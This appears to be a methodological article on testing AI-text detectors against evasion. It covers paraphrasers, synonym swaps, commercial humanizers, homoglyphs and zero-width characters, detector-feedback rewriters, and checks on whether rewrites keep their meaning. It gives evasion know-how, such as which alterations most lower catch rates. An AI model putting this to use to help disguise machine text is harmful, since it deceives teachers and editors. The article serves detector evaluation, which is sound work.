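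Other experiments also found that rewriting can make AI text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small Qwen model reworded 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two datasets. Light rewording made the answers easier to detect, which the paper attributes to the Qwen model adding its own patterns to ChatGPT's. Heavier rewording pushed many scores towards the middle of the scale, so changes in AUROC no longer matched changes in the share of texts scoring above a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Even then, on one of the datasets, no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 study by Rivera Soto and colleagues in which rewriting texts in another style raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92.

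A paraphraser's signature doesn't always make text look more machine-written. Shill and Nandi tested whether paraphrasing every text before scoring it would work as a defence, since an evader can't control the output of someone else's paraphraser. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. Under Fast-DetectGPT, the average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. In this experiment, paraphrasing moved machine text strongly towards the human side, the opposite of what the rise in AUROC under DIPPER would suggest. In both cases, the paraphraser's habits replaced much of the original difference between the two groups.

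A detector may do well on rewrites partly because it recognises the paraphraser's output. Results from a single paraphraser are therefore weak evidence for a general claim about the detector. Using two or three paraphrasers built on different models shows whether the result depends on one of them.

### Swapping words for synonyms

A synonym rewriter keeps the sentences as they are and replaces individual words. Of RAID's eleven alterations, this one cost Binoculars the most AUROC.

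A synonym is usually less probable than the word the model chose, so substituting one lowers the detector's score. Shill and Nandi report the drop in the machine texts' scores as a fraction of the gap between the average human and machine scores. With Binoculars, the drop was 0.74 of that gap. With Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL, it was 1.14, so the average rewritten machine text scored lower than the average unaltered human text.

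For the two trained classifiers, the shifts were only 0.09 and 0.14. Shill and Nandi say that these detectors rely on word choice and style, and that a synonym changes neither. A synonym does seem to change word choice, but the point about style is plausible because sentence structure, punctuation and the order of ideas stay the same. The classifiers still caught between a quarter and a third less machine text after the swaps, and even then Binoculars caught more than either of them.

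In 2024, Wang and colleagues had already found this difference between the two families of detector when they tested several kinds of paraphraser on news-style text by GPT-J. Detectors that rely on token probabilities kept on average 62% of their original AUROC, and trained classifiers kept 92%.

A high average similarity doesn't prove that every synonym swap kept the meaning. For example, "sound" can mean "healthy", but not in "a sound argument". Synonym rewrites therefore have to pass the same meaning check as any others.

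### Paraphrasing again and again

Repeated passes are a cheap way to make a rewriter stronger, since they need neither the detector's score nor a better model. TH-Bench includes a rewriter that runs DIPPER five times in a row. These are its results on essays:

| | Original | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of log-likelihood | 0.913 | 0.832 | 0.466 |
| AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.773 |
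| AUROC of Binoculars | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| AUROC of RADAR | 0.947 | 0.913 | 0.962 |
| Similarity to the original | – | 0.872 | 0.522 |

After five passes, log-likelihood did no better than guessing, and Fast-DetectGPT was clearly less accurate. Binoculars stayed fairly accurate, and RADAR did slightly better than on the originals. But the similarity scores in the last row make these results hard to interpret. They measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Identical texts score 1. The essays scored 0.522, so many of them probably no longer meant the same as the originals. News articles scored even lower, at 0.416. If a tester discarded every rewrite whose meaning had changed, the effect on the detectors might be much smaller, or there might be too few rewrites left to measure it.

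*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) used newer models and much shorter texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed sentences from existing collections of human text, and a language model then paraphrased the results three times. When the detectors compared a human text with a machine text, RADAR's AUROC was 0.910 before paraphrasing and 0.909 after it, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.787 to 0.606. When the detectors judged one text at a time, RADAR's AUROC went from 0.793 to 0.797, while Binoculars' fell from 0.579 to 0.428, which is worse than guessing.

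Zha and colleagues claim that detectors with over 90% accuracy on direct model output "fail catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text. Their results only partly support this. Paraphrasing did not lower RADAR's AUROC, and Binoculars was already close to chance on the original sentences, probably because they are so short. The near-total failures came in a different task, where detectors had to distinguish text paraphrased once from text paraphrased three times, which few detector users need to do. RADAR's results at a 1% false-alarm rate are more worrying. It caught about 6% of single texts both before and after paraphrasing, so it would catch almost nothing in practice despite its stable AUROC.

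A better paraphraser may also lose less of the meaning on each pass. In a separate experiment, Zha and colleagues had a Qwen model paraphrase 100 human texts ten times. The distance from the originals (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.085 after two passes and 0.134 after ten. Five passes of DIPPER produced a distance of 0.48 on the TH-Bench essays. The two studies used different embeddings and texts, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. If the gap is real, repeated paraphrasing with a current model would leave far more valid rewrites than the DIPPER results suggest, and older conclusions about how much meaning is lost through repetition would no longer apply.

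### Commercial humanizers

Humanizers are tools that reword AI text so that detectors will miss it. Their makers advertise mainly to students. *DAMAGE* examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that some only replace words, while others rewrite whole paragraphs, adding or deleting sentences. The tools built on language models tended to stray further from the source.

The quality varied just as much. *DAMAGE* sorted the tools into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness, then asked GPT-4o whether each original or its humanized version was more fluent and coherent. GPT-4o chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best tier, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the worst. The worst tools inserted invented citations, stray comments and nonsensical sentences. A detector that misses such text has failed, but a teacher would hardly need one to notice that something was wrong,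 so the best tier is a more informative test.

Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, ran 201 machine-generated texts through GPTinf, a commercial humanizer whose maker claims it bypasses all detectors. The F1 score of Binoculars fell from 0.750 to 0.553, and that of a RoBERTa classifier they had trained fell from 0.759 to 0.659. A third method used only five simple measurements, such as average word length and variation in sentence length. Its F1 score fell least, from 0.721 to 0.668.

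The direction of these results matches the effect of synonyms on the two families of detector, but the sizes are doubtful. Shportko and Verbitsky measured the first figure for each detector on a large general test set, and the second on the 201 humanized texts plus 201 human ones. F1 changes with the proportion of machine text in the set, so part of each drop could come from the change of test set. They should have scored the same 201 texts before humanizing them. They also say the RoBERTa classifier showed almost no degradation, but their own numbers show its F1 falling by a tenth of a point, half as much as Binoculars' did. They humanized so few texts because they couldn't automate GPTinf and had to enter the texts by hand.

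*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a more drastic 2026 result, in which Gu and colleagues got humanized text past five detectors 92% of the time on average. Rewriters that use the detector's feedback lower catch rates further. Shill and Nandi cite one from 2026 that reduced the average catch rate to 0.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing still evades detection, but only with a paraphraser designed for that purpose. Most of the evidence on Binoculars fits this conclusion. The evidence on older detectors fits less well, since a single DIPPER pass made them miss most of the texts they had caught. A good result against DIPPER is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do against a determined evader. Someone who runs a rewrite test can reasonably use DIPPER for comparison with earlier studies, a current chatbot for ordinary rewording, and a good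 humanizer for deliberate evasion, and report the three catch rates separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many texts went to each.

Testers should save all of every rewriter's outputs, including the failures, because a rewriter that fails on one text in ten is a weaker threat than it would seem from its successes alone. Shill and Nandi, for example, had to drop a paraphrase that contained only an ellipsis.

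### Character tricks are a different test

Some alterations change the characters but not the wording. An evader can insert zero-width characters, which take up no space, or replace Latin letters with homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look the same. The text looks unchanged to a reader, but the detector receives different tokens.

Homoglyphs and zero-width characters can greatly change how well a detector performs. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 test by Creo and Pudasaini in which homoglyphs lowered the average performance of seven detectors from 0.64 to −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. In Shill and Nandi's test, zero-width characters cut the catch rate of the ChatGPT Detector from 23% to zero. But they raised that of log-likelihood from 21% to 95%, because a model assigns unusually high probability to text full of such characters.

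Cleaning the text before scoring it removes most of this effect. Shill and Nandi removed the zero-width characters, replaced look-alike letters with the Latin ones they imitate, reduced repeated spaces to one, and converted any remaining unusual characters to their standard forms. They then scored the cleaned texts with the original thresholds. The last column of the table gives the catch rate after cleaning as a share of the catch rate on unaltered text, over the nine detectors.

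| Alteration | Texts restored exactly | Catch rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 97% | 99% to 100% |
| Homoglyphs | 31% | 86% to 103% |
| Extra spaces | 0% | 90% to 100% |

Exact restoration rates were low for homoglyphs and spaces, but the remaining differences were tiny. For homoglyphs, the main cause was a single look-alike for the capital I that was missing from the list of look-alikes. In DetectRL, cleaning recovered only 16% to 91% of the catch rate, because that benchmark's homoglyph attack also replaces words, and cleaning cannot recover the original words. For the same reason, cleaning restored none of the synonym or paraphrase rewrites.

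More thorough cleaning can do harm. Shill and Nandi's own list of 47 look-alike letters removed 62% of the substituted characters, while the full Unicode list of 1,861 removed 98%. But with the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more ordinary human text as AI-written. The full list also replaces characters that belong in the text, and it changed 15% of the documents that had no substitutions.

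Character tricks don't belong in a rewrite test, because they involve no rewriting. Every text altered this way would pass the meaning check automatically, and the result would depend mainly on whether anyone had cleaned the input. Combining tricks with rewording would also make the catch rate meaningless, since a detector could do badly on one and well on the other. It is better to clean all the texts in the same way, including the human texts that set the threshold, and say so in the report. Cleaning also removes stray characters that a humanizer may have left in its output. A separate test can measure how a detector handles uncleaned text.

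### Retesting a detector that has trained on rewrites

When a detector does poorly on rewrites, the obvious response is to add rewrites to its training data. This often works very well against the same kind of rewrite. To find out whether the detector has also improved on other kinds, the tester needs a rewriter whose output was not in the training data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. They started with a trained classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and tried many ways of making it more robust. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get machine text past the detector, so lower is better. The last column gives results for an adversary they designed, which uses the detector's feedback.

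| Training | Small edits | Paraphrase | Adversary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.7% | 70.6% | 96.6% |
| On edited text | 4.6% | 54.7% | 87.1% |
| On paraphrased text | 32.3% | 6.3% | 84.3% |
| RADAR's method | 18.8% | 2.1% | 71.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 8.9% | 3.5% | 46.1% |

Li and colleagues found that training the classifier on edited text nearly eliminated the damage from edits, but more than half of the paraphrases still fooled it. Training it on paraphrases largely protected it against paraphrases but left it vulnerable to edits. They would have missed these weaknesses if they had tested each version only on the kind of text it was trained on.

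Their own method trains the detector and the adversary together, so that the examples get harder as the detector improves. The adversary only replaces words, yet this training cut the success rate of paraphrasing from 70.6% to 3.5%, which is good evidence that some kinds of robustness carry over to a new kind of rewriting. But the adversary used in training still succeeded 46% of the time. The gains also depend on the underlying network. The same training cut the success rate of paraphrasing from 82% to 2% with the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, but only from 97% to 43% with ALBERT Large, a small network.

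An attack success rate, like a catch rate, means little without the false alarm rate. A detector that has gone through more training produces new scores, so its old threshold no longer corresponds to a known false alarm rate. Before the retest, the tester has to calibrate it again on human text. It then makes sense to report three catch rates at the new threshold:

- on unaltered machine text, to check that the training hasn't made the detector worse at its ordinary job;
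- on new texts from a rewriter that was part of the training;
- on the same texts from a rewriter that was not.

The gap between the last two figures shows how much the detector depends on recognising a familiar rewriter. The source texts must also be new to the detector, or it could recognise their content. The unseen rewriter should be built on a different model, because two humanizers with different names may well run on the same model and leave the same patterns in the text.

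The evidence on transfer to unseen rewriters is mixed. TH-Bench trained a version of Fast-DetectGPT and the small BERT classifier on one attack at a time and tested them on the others. In general, the other attacks remained about as effective as before. But training on a word-substitution attack harmed the Fast-DetectGPT version, which then did badly against every other attack. The word substitutions had given machine text lower scores than human text, so the detector had probably learned that a low score indicates machine text, which is wrong for nearly all other machine text.

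*DAMAGE* reports more encouraging results. Its developers at Pangram added humanized text to their classifier's training data, and they report that it remained robust against humanizers it hadn't seen, and even against a rewriter they had tuned to evade it. They humanized both human and machine texts and kept the original labels, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat signs of humanizing as proof of machine authorship. Including output from all the humanizers significantly raised false alarms, but using only output from the best tier improved detection across humanizers and kept false alarms low. The humanized texts made up only 0.68% of the data, though the developers repeated them 18 times. Pangram was testing its own product on humanizers it chose, so an outside test with newer tools would carry more weight.

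A different approach is to let the detector adapt while in use. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 method by Ren and colleagues that raised performance on adversarial material from 24.1% to 90.5% in this way. If such a detector changes from one text to the next, the order of the texts could affect the result. The tester would have to reset the detector to the same saved state before scoring the originals, scoring the rewrites, and calibrating the threshold.

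## Discarding rewrites that change the meaning

A rewrite test checks whether the same content can get past the detector in other words. Suppose a rewriter turns an essay on the causes of the First World War into one on life in the trenches, and the detector doesn't flag it. This isn't a counterexample to the claim that the detector can catch the original essay in any wording, because the new essay has different content.

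Counting rewrites that change the meaning usually makes the detector look weaker than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 rewrites keep the meaning, and the detector flags 49 of those and 6 of the other 30. It catches 55% of all the rewrites but 70% of the ones that keep the meaning. Counting the others can also make the detector look stronger than it is, for instance if a rewriter replaces arguments with stock phrases that the detector easily recognises.

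Research on other language tasks suggests that discarding rewrites that change the meaning can have a very large effect on the measured success rate. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked models on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. An attack tries to alter a text so that the model changes its answer but a person would not. On film reviews, eight attacks succeeded 63% of the time on average, but only 6% of the time when Wang and colleagues counted only the altered texts that passed their checks.

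They conclude that around 90% of the altered texts change the meaning or mislead human readers too. This is an overstatement, because the figure includes the 60% to 80% of texts that automatic filters removed for fooling one model but not two others, or for changing too many words. Of the texts that human annotators read, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different answer. People therefore still rejected a large share of the texts they read, between 50% and 70%.

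The tester has to check whether each rewrite both evades the detector and keeps the original meaning. Zheng and colleagues score evasion and similarity separately in TH-Bench, but two separate averages don't show how many rewrites do both. If half of a rewriter's outputs evade the detector and half keep their meaning, the share that do both could be anything from zero to 50%.

### How much loss to tolerate

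One objection is that a cheat may not care about exact meaning. A student who wants a passing grade might hand in an essay with a wrong date and a missing paragraph, so discarding such essays leaves a real threat untested.

This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but some limit is necessary. Someone who accepts any loss of meaning can evade every detector by handing in a page from an old novel. The tester should therefore state how much loss is acceptable and, where possible, report the catch rate at several levels. Here is an invented example with 400 rewrites:

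| Tolerance | Valid rewrites | Still flagged | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: every claim, name and number survives | 160 | 104 | 65% |
| Medium: details may be missing, but nothing is false | 280 | 154 | 55% |
| Loose: the main argument survives | 360 | 180 | 50% |

A reader can then choose the row that fits the use. A journal editor who worries about machine-written medical papers needs the strict row, because a wrong dose would make the paper worthless to its author too. The loose row may be closer to what students would accept in school essays. If the three rates hardly differ, the choice of tolerance doesn't matter much.

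### Similarity scores

The fastest check compares embeddings. An encoder turns the source and the rewrite into lists of numbers, and the tester accepts the rewrite if the cosine similarity between them is above a cutoff. This takes a fraction of a second per text and reliably rejects a rewrite on a different subject.

Similarity scores are bad at detecting small changes that reverse a claim. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence from a notice about grants for former Fulbright scholars, which says that additional funding may be available in fiscal year 2001. Adding "not" after "may" produces a sentence whose similarity to the original is 0.98. Two other sentences, both affirmative and differing by two words, have a similarity of only 0.96, so any cutoff that accepts this harmless pair also accepts the negated one.

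Other edits cause the same problem as negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists two that keep nearly all the words but change the meaning. One attaches a description to the wrong thing, as when "a new drug for an old disease" becomes "an old drug for a new disease". The other swaps roles, as when "the bank sued the customer" becomes "the customer sued the bank". The problem may be partly due to what encoders are supposed to measure. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of similarity in this research is based mainly on topic and leaves out information such as negation.

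Changed numbers are just as hard to spot. Shill and Nandi report that RAID's texts with altered digits have an average similarity of 0.997 to the source. That average is slightly inflated because 47% of the texts contained nothing to change. If those texts have a similarity of 1, the others average about 0.994, which is what the same measure gives for texts with a few spelling mistakes.

For each token in the rewrite, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the source, then averages these similarities. It does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. This makes it better than one overall embedding at detecting that a passage has no counterpart, but averaging can still hide a small change that reverses the meaning. Suppose a rewrite copies a 40-token sentence and adds "not". If the 40 copied tokens match perfectly and "not" matches its nearest counterpart at 0.5, the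 first average is 40.5/41, or 0.988.

Rewrites that reuse the source's words also score better on both measures. A strict cutoff therefore tends to discard the most thorough rewrites, even accurate ones, and keep minor edits.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the source entails the rewrite, the rewriter has added nothing, and if the rewrite also entails the source, nothing has been lost. A faithful rewrite must meet both conditions, so the tester uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities.

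Take the sentence about the Fulbright grants again, but suppose that the source contains the "not" and the rewriter drops it:

1. The source states that additional funding may not be available, and the rewrite states that it may be.
2. The similarity is 0.98, so the rewrite passes a cutoff of 0.95.
3. Does the source entail the rewrite? No, because the possibility that there is no money doesn't imply the possibility that there is some.
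4. Does the rewrite entail the source? No, for the same reason in reverse.
5. The rewrite fails, and the tester discards it.

Strictly speaking, the two sentences don't contradict each other, because funding that may be available may also be unavailable. A tester who discarded only contradictions could therefore keep this rewrite. These answers follow from the definition of entailment, but a real model can get them wrong.

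Checking only whether the source entails the rewrite can miss a change in meaning. In Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*, a ChatGPT essay said dogs descended from wolves "at least 15,000 years ago", and a humanizer changed this to "centuries ago". Taken literally, the source entails the rewrite, since 15,000 years is 150 centuries, but the rewrite doesn't entail the source, because "centuries ago" would also be true of something that happened in 1700.

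Two-way entailment can also be too strict, because it can discard a rewrite that few teachers would call a different essay. For example, shortening "renewable energy sources such as solar and wind power" to "solar and wind power" narrows the claim, so the rewrite no longer entails the source.

Long texts are also harder to check, because developers commonly train entailment models on pairs of short texts, and one wrong sentence may have little effect on the result for a whole essay. The tester can instead check that the rewrite entails each sentence of the source and that the source entails each sentence of the rewrite. But if the model wrongly fails 5% of accurate sentences and its errors are independent, a faithful essay of 30 sentences passes in one direction only 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of the time. It is therefore better to send the failed sentences to a person than to discard the whole essay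 automatically.

### Names, numbers and negations

A simple program can check whether a rewrite keeps some specific details. This takes little compute, but someone has to write the rules. The checker in *Humanized but Still True?* extracts numbers and dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages of at least three words from each source, then looks for each one in the rewrite. It compares numbers by value, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million". A name counts as kept if the surname or a standard acronym appears in the rewrite, and a quotation must appear word for word.

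The study applied this checker to the output of 11 commercial humanizers, taken from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. The leaderboard scores only readability, evasion and embedding similarity. Twenty of its 33 source texts contained at least one detail the checker could look up. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts.

Most of the damage was to quotations, which makes the result look worse than it is, because only 6 of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The rest included sample phrases and rhetorical questions, which a rewriter can rephrase without making anything false. When quotations are excluded, the tools changed a name or number in 11% to 58% of texts, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 texts per tool. A tool that altered 7 of them could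 have a true rate anywhere from 18% to 57%.

Humanizing can do less damage than this. The same study ran an open humanizer on fact-heavy passages from US federal agencies. Across four versions of the model, the humanizer lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names.

Among the commercial tools, good evasion and heavy damage didn't clearly go together. UndetectedGPT altered details in 35% of the texts, and commercial detectors gave its output an average probability of 0.87 of being human. Undetectable AI altered details in 55%, yet its output scored only 0.13. Over all 11 tools, the correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, which is wide enough to include a substantial trade-off or none at all. The tester therefore can't infer how much a tool damaged the text from how well it evaded detection.

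The checker doesn't check for negation, so a tester who relies on this method should also compare negating words sentence by sentence. A mismatch is a reason to look at the sentence but doesn't prove an error, because "did not succeed" can properly become "failed". Even with this addition, the method misses invented claims, reversed causes, and dropped arguments that contained no names or numbers, so it can expose some unfaithful rewrites but can't confirm that a rewrite is faithful.

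### Models and people as judges

A language model can compare the whole rewrite with the original. It can detect that a rewrite has reversed cause and effect, which no similarity score reliably does, and it costs far less than human readers. However, its error rate on a particular kind of text is unknown until someone checks its verdicts. Asking the model to list every claim that the rewrite has lost, added or altered is more useful than asking for an overall score from 1 to 5, because a person can quickly check each item on the list.

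Human readers are the standard for all the other checks, but they disagree with each other. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked ten people about each pair of texts, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Some of that disagreement is only between "agree" and "strongly agree", but one reader's answer is still not enough.

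Morris and colleagues warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because they tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserve the original meaning. They also recommend including some pairs with an obvious answer, so the tester can exclude people who aren't paying attention.

*Adversarial GLUE* used only annotators who got at least 85% of 20 practice examples right. Five of them read each altered text, and at least four had to agree on the original answer. This tests whether the answer to a task stays the same, but the meaning can change even when the answer doesn't. One example in the finished benchmark asks which strangers have "infected" your life the most, where the original had "influenced". The annotators had to decide whether it was the same question as another one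 about influence, and they could reasonably say yes because they could guess what the writer meant. A rewrite test should at least count that sentence as damaged.

Human checking is affordable for a sample. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per answer in 2020, so ten answers on each of 500 pairs would have cost $300. Their texts were mostly short reviews, and essays would cost considerably more to check. A sensible approach is to have simple checks reject the obvious failures, a model judge the rest, and people review the doubtful cases and a random sample of all pairs.

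### What the fidelity figures do to a catch rate

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) optimised a rewriter to evade detectors and applied most of these automatic checks to its output. The study used 14,656 machine-written texts from MAGE, a public benchmark, and four detectors: Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector and a classifier that comes with MAGE. The catch rates below are averages over the four detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate.

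| Machine text | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | Two-way entailment | Judge's similarity (1 to 5) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | – | 45.0% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.967 | 4.06 | 28.4% |
| Detector-optimised | 0.901 | 0.868 | 0.316 | 2.64 | 2.4% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.923 | 0.773 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 3.4% |

GPT-5-nano judged 500 altered texts of each kind without being told which method had produced them. The catch rate of 2.4% is higher than the 0.1% that Shill and Nandi cite for the same rewriter, but still extremely low.

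The optimised rewrites score only a little lower than the ordinary paraphrases on similarity, but their entailment score is two thirds lower, and the judge's rating drops from around "mostly the same" to below the middle of the scale. Ranganath and Ramesh acknowledge this loss of meaning and present their rewriter as a stress test for detectors, not as the equal of a good paraphraser.

The last row of the table shows that automatic checks can also give low scores to texts whose meaning hasn't changed. Homoglyphs change no words, yet these texts have the lowest BERTScore in the table, and the judge rates them barely above the optimised rewrites. Homoglyphs need to be changed back to ordinary letters before running these checks, just as they do before running a detector.

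Some of the fall in entailment may also be due to errors by the entailment model. Ranganath and Ramesh used DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that a model of the same type, tested on the same task, was about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs but only 52% to 58% accurate on adversarial ones. The optimised rewrites are unusually worded, so the entailment model may have failed to recognise some accurate ones. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because the separate judge also gave the rewrites a low rating.

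How much higher could the catch rate be if the tester discarded the invalid rewrites? The answer has a simple upper limit. Suppose there are *N* rewrites, a share *v* of them is valid, and the detector flags a share *c* of all *N*. Then:

- the number of valid rewrites is *vN*;
- the number of flagged rewrites, valid or not, is *cN*;
- the number of rewrites that are both valid and flagged can't be more than *cN*;
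- so the catch rate on valid rewrites is at most *cN* ÷ *vN* = *c*/*v*.

The limit is exact when every flagged rewrite is valid. If *c* is larger than *v*, the limit exceeds 100% and is no help. At most (1 − *v*)*N* of the flagged rewrites can be invalid, so the lower limit on the catch rate for valid rewrites is (*c* − (1 − *v*))/*v*, or zero if that is negative.

With *c* = 2.4%, the catch rate on valid rewrites is at most 7.6% if *v* is 0.316, and at most 24% if *v* is 0.1. Both values of *v* are only illustrations. The 0.316 is an average probability, not the share of rewrites that pass. The average would be the same if 31.6% of rewrites scored 1 and the rest 0, or if every rewrite scored 0.316, in which case none would pass a cutoff of 0.5. At that cutoff, *v* is between 0 and 0.63, because if more than 63% of rewrites scored at least 0.5, the average would be above 0.316 even if all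 the others scored zero.

The same reasoning gives a much narrower range for the ordinary paraphrases. Their average score is 0.967, so at most 6.6% of them can score below 0.5, and *v* is at least 0.934. The catch rate on those that pass is therefore between 23% and 30%, and discarding the others hardly changes it.

The average over four detectors also hides a large difference between the MAGE classifier, which caught 8.9% of the optimised rewrites, and the other three, which each caught 0.2%. The table gives the highest possible catch rate on valid rewrites.

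| Valid share *v* | Average of four | MAGE classifier | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.316 | 7.6% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 89% | 2% |

The MAGE classifier caught 84% of the unaltered texts. If only a tenth of the rewrites were valid, its poor result on the rewrites could come entirely from the invalid ones. The other three detectors caught only 20% to 39% of the unaltered texts, so they perform badly even under that pessimistic assumption.

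Rewrites that evade detectors don't always lose this much meaning. Another detector-optimised method in the same comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, had a similarity of 0.973 and an entailment of 0.965, almost the same as ordinary paraphrasing. It lowered the average catch rate to 21.7%, a modest gain over 28.4%, and discarding invalid rewrites would barely change that gain.

Ranganath and Ramesh also report that 100% of the optimised rewrites are "valid", but a text only needs to have at least ten words and be at most three times as long as the original to count. Whether a paper's "valid" score can be used as *v* depends on how the paper defines the word.

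### Setting the cutoff against human judgements

A similarity cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95 can be strict for one encoder and loose for another, because their scores fall in different ranges. The tester has to find the score at which readers judge that two texts mean the same thing.

Morris and colleagues checked whether two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve meaning when they replace words with synonyms to fool text classifiers. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree", and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". TextFooler used a sentence encoder to check its changes, but the similarity cutoff was too low.

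Morris and colleagues then generated new texts at five cutoffs from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per cutoff. At 0.98, the average rating reached about 4. They also raised the minimum similarity between each replaced word and its substitute to 0.9 and added a grammar check. With these stricter rules, TextFooler's success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

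Copying the 0.98 cutoff would be a mistake. When Morris and colleagues removed the rule about single words and kept the sentence cutoff, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, so the rule about single words accounted for most of the earlier fall. The human ratings therefore support the two cutoffs only in combination, and only for one encoder and for texts in which a few words differ. A sentence cutoff of 0.98 would accept the Fulbright sentence with the added "not", and it could well discard most of the ordinary paraphrases in Ranganath and Ramesh's test. Those paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.974 under another encoder, although their entailment was 0.967.

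For a rewrite test, calibration could go like this:

1. Take pairs of sources and rewrites from every rewriter in the test, including pairs with low, middling and high scores.
2. Have several people judge each pair by the stated tolerance, without knowing the detector's score or the rewriter.
3. At each possible cutoff, count how many unfaithful rewrites the check accepts and how many faithful ones it rejects.
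4. Choose a cutoff, then measure both errors again on pairs that played no part in the choice.

The check can distort the measured catch rate by rejecting faithful rewrites or accepting unfaithful ones. Suppose people judge 200 pairs and find 120 faithful and 80 unfaithful. The detector flags 72 of the 120 faithful rewrites, so its true catch rate is 60%. The check rejects 12 faithful rewrites, mostly because their wording is very different from the source, and the detector flags only 2 of those. That leaves 70 flagged out of 108, or 65%, which makes the detector look better than it is. The check also accepts 20 unfaithful rewrites, of which the detector flags 4. The final rate is 74 out of 128, or 58%, which is close to the true rate only because the two errors happen to offset each other in this example.

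The check in this example wrongly accepts 20 of 80 unfaithful rewrites, or 25%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 35%. A tester who can collect only 200 judgements should report that range along with the estimate. Reporting the two error rates separately for each rewriter also helps, since a check that works on synonym swaps may fail on free paraphrases.

The check must be independent of the rewriter. If a rewriter keeps only outputs that score well on a certain encoder, a high score on that encoder is little evidence that the meaning was kept. TextFooler's outputs, for example, had all passed a similarity test, but human readers were still unsure about them. A language model also shouldn't judge its own rewrites, because it may repeat the misreading that caused the error.

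The people or models that validate the check should be independent too. In *Humanized but Still True?*, the AI assistant that wrote the checker also labelled the first 40 pairs, and by its labels all 33 of the checker's alarms were correct. When a different AI system examined 20 other pairs, it accepted only 26 of 31 alarms. Two of the five disputed alarms flagged exact conversions such as "two decades" to "twenty years", which the checker's rules count as changes but most readers would not. No human labelled any of the pairs, so the second result shows only that two AI systems mostly agree.

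Finally, the tester should set the cutoff for discarding rewrites before seeing the detector's results on them. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to look harder for faults in rewrites the detector missed than in those it caught.

### Has anyone shown that synonym swaps keep the meaning?

Shill and Nandi call synonym substitution "meaning-preserving" and say it keeps the meaning better than paraphrasing. Their only evidence is the average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for DIPPER's paraphrases. They don't name the encoder, and they report no entailment scores or human judgements.

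That is not enough to establish the claim. Synonym swaps changed 21% of the word positions and paraphrasing changed 96%, so a measure that rewards shared words would score the swaps higher even if both were equally faithful. RAID's altered numbers score 0.997 on the same measure, even though changing a number changes the meaning.

The closest evidence from human readers suggests the opposite. On short film reviews, TextFooler replaced 19% of the words, about the same share as in Shill and Nandi's texts, and readers rated the results 3.37 out of 5 on average. With the stricter rules, it replaced 11% and the average rating rose to 4.18. But TextFooler searches for swaps that change a classifier's prediction, and these may be worse synonyms than average, so its ratings are a reason to doubt other synonym swaps but don't show how good those swaps are.

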